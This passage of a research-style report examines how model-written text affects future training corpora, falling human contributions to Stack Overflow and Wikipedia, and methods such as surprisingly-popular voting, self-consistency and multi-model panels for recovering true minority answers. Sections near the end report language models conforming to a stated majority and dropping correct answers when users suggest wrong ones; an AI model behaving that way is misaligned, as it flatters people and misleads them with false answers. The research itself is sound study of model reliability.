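
q′ = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

Here q is the share of facts the current model gets right, and q′ is the next model's share. The next model learns a fact from fresh text with probability φ. If it doesn't, and the current model gets the fact right, the next model learns it from copied text with probability σ. Le estimated φ and σ from the world in which nobody moved, then changed only u. For people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the predicted share of stale answers by 1.5. The method failed for the 200 most-mentioned people, because accuracy on their facts barely fell in the world where nobody moved and Le could not estimate φ and σ separately.

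A change of subject does much less harm than a change of fact. When Le gradually switched the fresh text from one part of two books to another, word-counting models lacked some of the new vocabulary, but little of what they had copied became false. OPT's coverage of rare words was the same whether its Wikipedia text came from the same articles in every generation or from new ones each time.

### Who keeps supplying fresh text?

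These experiments supply fresh text at a fixed rate, but real people may write less of it when they can ask a model. Le therefore modelled people and language models together. People who find out the facts for themselves write down what they found, while those who ask the model write down its answer. Models also generate a share s of the corpus directly, and the next model is trained on all of this text.

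People again switch to whichever option pays more, so the model's accuracy settles at 1 − c. The fresh share of the corpus has to equal Rogers' x. Since people write only part of the corpus, the share of people who must find out is higher:

h = x / (1 − s)

In the example, x is 44%. If models directly write 24% of the corpus, asking the model is as worthwhile as finding out only when 58% of people find out. If models write more than 56%, asking is less worthwhile even when every human writer has found out.

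In Le's simulation, people's average payoff rose when the model arrived, because most of its training text came from people who had found out the facts for themselves. The payoff then fell back to its old level as more people relied on the model and their copied answers filled the next corpus.

If copying is imperfect, someone must keep finding out the facts firsthand, even when they never change. With c = 0.2 and models that pass on a fact 95% of the time, about 17% of the corpus must be fresh. The share must be higher if a model gives only the most common answer, because it keeps giving the old answer until the new one has a majority. In a simulation with u = 0.05 and c = 0.3, the necessary share was 12% for a model that copied answers in proportion to their frequency and 32% for one that followed the majority.

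The strict paradox holds only if finding out reduces everyone's payoff by the same amount. When Le let that reduction vary from 0 to 0.6 across people, with models writing 30% of the text, the model's accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. The gains went to people with large reductions, while those who kept finding out for themselves were no better off.

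Le's model also assumes that people who find out publish as much as people who ask. If those who find out publish half as much (r = 0.5 in the over-representation formula), 62% of people must find out to keep 44% of human writing fresh, even before counting text that models write directly. Le has tested the supply model only in simulations, not against how people actually behave.

### Are people writing and investigating less?

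The steepest decline is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. The 1,442 questions in July 2026 were 0.7% of the monthly peak in March 2014. These figures leave out deleted questions, so the true decline is probably steeper.

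ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can't explain the whole decline in Stack Overflow questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and many users blamed hostile moderation. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. The number of questions per year fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

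*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. Questions declined fastest for the languages that already had the most. The share of Python questions that were basic fell from 33% to 7%. This fall was concentrated in well-covered topics, where a model trained on the site should give its best answers.

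A similar pattern could appear without AI if the archive already answered most easy questions, but Han and colleagues found no comparable shift between topics from 2019 to 2022. They also cite research showing that Reddit, where people go more for social contact, did not decline in the same way. These findings and the timing make AI the most likely cause of most of the recent fall, though poor moderation may have made people quicker to leave.

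A fall in questions on Stack Overflow doesn't prove that people investigate less. The person asking usually wants to copy an answer, and the person replying may be the one who investigated. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot may also test the solution thoroughly, but the exchange stays private, so other people can't read the tested answer and future models can't learn from it.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, also studied answers. In the year after ChatGPT's release, users who had mostly answered questions wrote significantly fewer answers. Users who had mostly asked questions began to write more. Their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and question askers accepted a smaller share of them. This fits Le's assumption that people who ask a model pass on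 what it told them, but similar wording doesn't prove that they used a chatbot.

Wikipedia shows no comparable collapse. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 25 years of edits to the English edition. Article edits peaked around 2007 and had since fallen by about 55%, mostly long before chatbots. ChatGPT's release had no clear lasting effect on the balance between editing articles and discussing them, but because article editing was the baseline for this comparison, the study could not test whether ChatGPT had reduced it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes other research that found muted effects on editing and a growing share of model-written text in new articles.

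AI may affect Wikipedia more slowly by reducing the number of readers, some of whom would have become editors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. After Google introduced them in the United States, search visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month, compared with the same articles in German and French. The effect was probably larger for searches that showed a summary, because many of the visits came from other countries or from searches without one.

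News publishers have more to lose, since visits bring them advertising revenue and subscribers. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran an experiment, described in ProMarket, in which a browser extension removed AI Overviews for a random subset of over 1,000 users. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025.

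AI Overviews can't account for all of that fall, because they became standard in the United States only in May 2024. Changes to search rankings, paywalls and social media also affect traffic. Google argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable. Some sites may also gain visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit, which the summaries often link to. The evidence that publishers are losing visits is strong, but none of these studies measured how much original reporting has disappeared.

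### When AI systems find things out themselves

Rogers' model could be too pessimistic about AI because today's systems do more than copy. They can run code, search the web, carry out experiments and prove theorems. This can change the result because people can use AI to find things out more easily, and AI systems can publish discoveries of their own.

Making investigation easier helps everyone even in Rogers' model, because everyone's payoff is 1 − c. If AI cuts c from 0.2 to 0.12 while u stays at 0.1, copied answers are right 88% of the time instead of 80%, and the share of people who find out for themselves rises from 44% to 81%. When c is 0.1 or less, copying has no advantage over finding out.

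If AI systems publish what they discover, their text adds new information, as fresh text does, so the accuracy of copied answers no longer depends only on people's willingness to investigate. In the example, if 90% of the corpus came from people or AI systems that had found the current truth, copied answers would be right 89% of the time.

Collins and colleagues simulated an AI system that could learn for itself. When learning required few resources and usually succeeded, the population's knowledge improved substantially, whether or not people checked the system's answers. When learning required few resources but often failed, the population ended up knowing less, unless people were already checking the answers. An AI system that often fails to learn for itself can therefore do more harm than one that only copies.

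How much AI lowers c depends on the question. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program, so models can correct even a popular mistake in mathematics or code without waiting for people to write about it. Testing a bat's eyesight still requires a bat and equipment, though AI could help design the test and analyse the results.

Web search makes a recent report easier to find, but only if someone has published one. If a town council changes its parking rules at a meeting that no reporter attends, and publishes no minutes, a chatbot that searches the web will find only the old rules. AI search can make such gaps more common if it takes readers away from the local newspaper that would have sent a reporter.

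## How can a true minority answer be recognised?

Discoveries and most false ideas both start out as minority answers. If 5% of the passages on a question disagree with the rest, the count alone doesn't show whether their writers know something others don't. What people expect others to say may provide further evidence.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and predict how many others would give each answer. They then chose the answer that was more common than people had predicted, even if only a minority gave it. They call this answer "surprisingly popular".

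One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know both percentages but not which one applies, and at first they consider the two cases equally likely. Each person treats their own inclination as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes gives Philadelphia a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of being the capital, so they predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no gives it a 20% chance and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

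The method works here because every prediction is a weighted average of 60% and 90%, so it can't be below the actual 60%. More generally, an answer is more common when it is true than when it is false. People who aren't certain that it is true allow for both cases, so on average they underestimate how many others will give it.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions to which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, but only the predictions differ. On average, people expect 81% to say yes to the first question and 42% to the second.

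The proof assumes a very large group of people who answer honestly, reason by Bayes' rule and agree on how common each answer would be in each case. Their private evidence must also be independent given the truth. If the available evidence is misleading, the method can only find the answer that fits it best, which may be false. With more than two options, several answers can be more common than predicted, so choosing between them takes a more detailed calculation.

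In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about state capitals, each of which named the state's largest city. The reduction was only 14% on general knowledge questions, partly because most predictions were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn the majority.

Most passages in a corpus give only an answer, but a few also contain a prediction of how other people would answer. For example, "Contrary to popular belief, bats can see" gives an answer and indicates that most people would disagree. Counting answers ignores this prediction.

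### Tests on language models

*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapts the idea to a single model. The method divides the probability the model gives an answer after the question by the probability it gives the same answer after a question mark alone, and picks the answer with the highest ratio. In Goel's example, the question is which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 50% after the question and 10% after the question mark alone, and gives The Hague 30% and 1%. Amsterdam's ratio is 5 and The Hague's is 30, so the method correctly picks The Hague.

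Dividing by an answer's general probability raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and Llama 2 models on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. The gain is hard to interpret because true and false answers in that test differ in form, and the division changes which forms the method favours. The ratio also measures how unusual an answer is in general, whereas the human version measures what people expect others to say.

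Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, followed the original method more closely. They put yes-or-no questions to five models, 25 times each at two temperatures, and also asked what percentage of language models would say yes. The surprisingly popular answer was not consistently more accurate than a majority vote. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, it changed individual models' accuracy by about −1 to +2 points. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That sample is small, and the test's developers had removed questions that leading models answered correctly, so models should be expected to do badly on it.

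In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four models judge 871 code review items. The surprisingly popular rule and its variants were about one point less accurate than a majority vote, but they gave better estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, reducing the average calibration error by 21% to 32%.

These results probably arise because the method needs a minority who know the truth and expect to be outnumbered. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital know something the others don't. Repeated samples from one model all come from the same parameters, so when the model answers "no", it has no knowledge that it lacked when it answered "yes". Different models could know different things, but they learn from overlapping text. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

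### Voting over repeated samples

A simpler approach, called self-consistency, is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. As in the plurality version of the jury theorem, this works well when wrong answers differ from one another, which they often do in mathematics. Because the vote counts only final answers, not whole solutions, it can find the correct answer even when the single most probable solution contains a mistake.

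It can't correct an error that the model makes more often than it gets the answer right. If p is the probability of the correct answer and w the probability of a more common wrong one, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the chance of N samples electing the correct answer is at most

exp(−N(√w − √p)²)

If each sample has a w = 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a p = 30% chance of giving the right one, a majority vote over 100 samples picks the right answer less than 0.6% of the time. A single sample would be right 30% of the time, so voting makes the model less accurate on this question.

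Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems. On those problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples. Raising the sampling temperature hardly helps. In their other tests, raising it from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in 2.9% of cases.

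The model's confidence may not reveal the error either. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model how likely each of its answers was to be true. The quarter it rated highest were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all its answers. Larger models' confidence may be more reliable, but using this model's confidence in a vote would have made the result worse.

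### Do different models make different mistakes?

Agreement between models should be stronger evidence than agreement between samples of one model, if the models make different errors. But models that are wrong about the same question often give the same wrong answer, according to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' summary of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025). Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same family share more errors.

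Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on models that act as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt. The main panel had ten judges, from five small open models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs with trusted labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the panel was therefore worth about 3.5 independent judges.

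More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small ones was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but because the small models were much less accurate, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

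*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, July 2026) seems to point the other way. Liu had the model Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing between them. One was a vote over the 12 solutions. Another was to have Qwen3 and three models from other companies each solve the problem once, independently, and pick the answer most of them agreed on.

| Test | Vote over one model's samples | Agreement between four models | At least one sample right | All four models give the same wrong answer |
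|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, up to ten options) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

On AIME, choosing solutions by agreement between models gave the correct one whenever it was available. The test has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain comes from six of them, but the method also scored clearly higher on a larger set of olympiad problems, at 72.6% against 65.4%. On GPQA the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

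The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Error correlation shows how often models are wrong together, but a vote fails only if enough of them give the same wrong answer. Ning Liu's formula for the worst case treats these separately. If four models are each right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, all four are wrong on 8.2% of questions, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. On a yes-or-no question, four wrong models must all give the same answer. But if each wrong model has a 30% chance of giving the most popular wrong answer, all four give it on 0.3⁴ × 8.2%, or 0.07%, of questions.

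Hossain and colleagues' judges chose between two responses, so any two judges that were wrong about a pair had chosen the same response. Ning Liu's models wrote their own answers to most of the mathematics problems, so they could be wrong in many different ways. The two studies also use different baselines. Ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones fall well short of ten independent judges, but they may still be better than resampling a single model, whose samples share most of its mistakes.

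Models can give the same wrong answer even when a question is open-ended. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got the same MATH problem wrong, their wrong answers matched 53% of the time. Ning Liu's figure for MATH-500 is close to zero largely because the models were seldom wrong, and it counts only cases in which all four agreed. "Are bats blind?" has only one possible wrong answer, so agreement between models is much weaker evidence there than in mathematics.

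Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both models accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving p at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found this drop in ρ when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

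They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer, by asking two models about a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they must share an error. But the method would miss the error if both models accepted "bats are blind" and rejected "bats can see", because those answers are consistent.

When models agree on an apparent error, the official answer is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

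### When one model is right and the others are wrong

A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared seven older models on 555 multiple-choice questions. For 99.8% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the most common answer was right for only 88.6%. The best single model scored 95.3%, and weighting each model by its past accuracy on similar subjects gave 96.2%. As with source weighting, a good track record allowed a minority to win, though the gain over the best single model was less than one percentage point.

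Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated such weights in *Beyond Majority Voting* without an answer key, using how often models agreed across many questions. If errors are independent, the best weight for a model of accuracy x on questions with K options is ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). On four-option questions, one model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and outvotes two that are right 60% of the time, which get 1.5 each. On questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%, so the popular wrong option usually still won.

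A model can also read all the candidate answers and choose one. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that this recovered the correct answer in 22% to 41% of cases where wrong answers had outvoted it. Those rates don't count any correct majorities that the model overturned.

### Models that follow a stated majority

Models can also abandon a minority answer when they see what others have said. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that every model they tested moved towards a majority answer stated in the prompt, whether or not its own first answer had been correct. The models conformed more when they were less certain.

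Recent models still conform to a majority. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times, then chose from four words after reading that other participants had all picked the same one. With ten participants, that word's share of the choices rose by 49 percentage points if the model had often used it before. The share rose by 30 points for an unused word similar in meaning to the model's favourite, and did not rise for an unused word with a very different meaning. Several words fitted each gap, so following the group wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the models conformed when the group's answer was plausible, and popular misconceptions usually are.

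Models are less likely to adopt a wrong majority answer when some of their peers dissent, though smaller models seem to need many dissenters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted a wrong answer 28% of the time when all seven peers gave it, 25% when two peers dissented, and 3.5% when four did. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7% of the time when their peers were unanimous, and less often with each additional dissenter. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims by talking to each other, and that it made little difference which models were connected.

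Making models less willing to change their answers would not solve this, because they would also reject corrections. Nee and colleagues tested how models respond when a user suggests a right or wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 8% of the time and accepted a correct suggestion 80% of the time. The small model SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, right or wrong. Developers can avoid some of the problem by collecting each model's answer before showing it the other models' answers, as Ning Liu did.

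### Checking against something outside the text

Suppose a model gives the true answer in 5% of its samples and the same false answer in the rest. A majority vote will almost never choose the true answer, but 100 samples have a 99.4% chance of including it at least once, and a reliable check can then pick it out. If the wrong answers differ from each other, the check must also reject nearly all of them, because there are 19 for every right one. If a check passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 84% of the answers it passes are right, but this falls to 34% if it passes 10% of wrong ones.

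Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it can establish a theorem that nobody previously believed. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Running code shows what it does with the inputs tested, but the tests may omit an input that makes it fail.

Measurement can answer questions about the physical world, such as whether a bat responds to light. It requires access to what is being measured, so it is of little use for most historical events. Claims about history, law or what somebody said depend on documents. Checking them means finding out where each author got the information and how many of the sources are independent, much as people traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to its origin. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, and no measurement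 can settle a disagreement about values.

A second language model is a weaker check than any of these, because it probably learned from much of the same text. A filter that keeps whatever looks plausible has a similar weakness, since it may find a true answer less plausible than a mistake it has seen more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites findings that models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because they wrote them, and that models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback.

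Developers can also train models on checkable answers, but it is unclear how much this helps on questions whose answers can't be checked. Ning Liu compared the four-model panel with four verifiers, models trained to score solutions to mathematics problems. The best verifier matched the panel on competition mathematics, but the panel beat all four on graduate science. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour reasoning it could already produce, as the evidence on power sampling suggests, it may improve the reasoning without supplying missing facts. The model could then still reason carefully from a false premise, such as that bats are blind.

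### What it costs to favour minority answers

A method that can overturn a false majority will sometimes overturn a true one. Suppose the minority is right on a share m of questions and the majority on the rest. The method switches to the minority answer in 30% of the cases where the minority is right, which is close to the average recovery rate in one of *PoTRE*'s tests, and in 5% of the cases where it is wrong, which is an invented figure. Accuracy then changes by

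0.3m − 0.05(1 − m)

| How often the minority is right | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% |
| 40% | 60% | 69% |

The method helps only if the minority is right on more than one question in seven. It would suit a collection of popular misconceptions, but on ordinary factual questions, where the majority is usually right, it would introduce more errors than it removed.

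The surprisingly popular method can pick a false answer when its believers know they are outnumbered. Imagine that 5% of people think the Moon landings were faked. The other 95% expect only 2% to say so, and the believers expect 20%. The average prediction is 2.9%, which is below the actual 5%, so the method picks the conspiracy theory. The proof that the method works doesn't cover this case because the two groups disagree about how common the belief would be, and because the believers' evidence is misleading. Goel's ratio can also favour an answer just because it is rare. If the model gave Utrecht a probability of 2% after the question about the Dutch government and 0.05% without it, Utrecht's ratio would be 40, and it would beat The Hague.

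Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions of consensus to flag questions that need a search, a tool or a person. A method that favours minority answers could be used in the same way. In the example where the minority is right 10% of the time, the method disagrees with the majority on 7.5% of questions. If someone checks only those questions and always finds the truth, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, whereas accepting the method's answers without checking lowers it to 88.5%.
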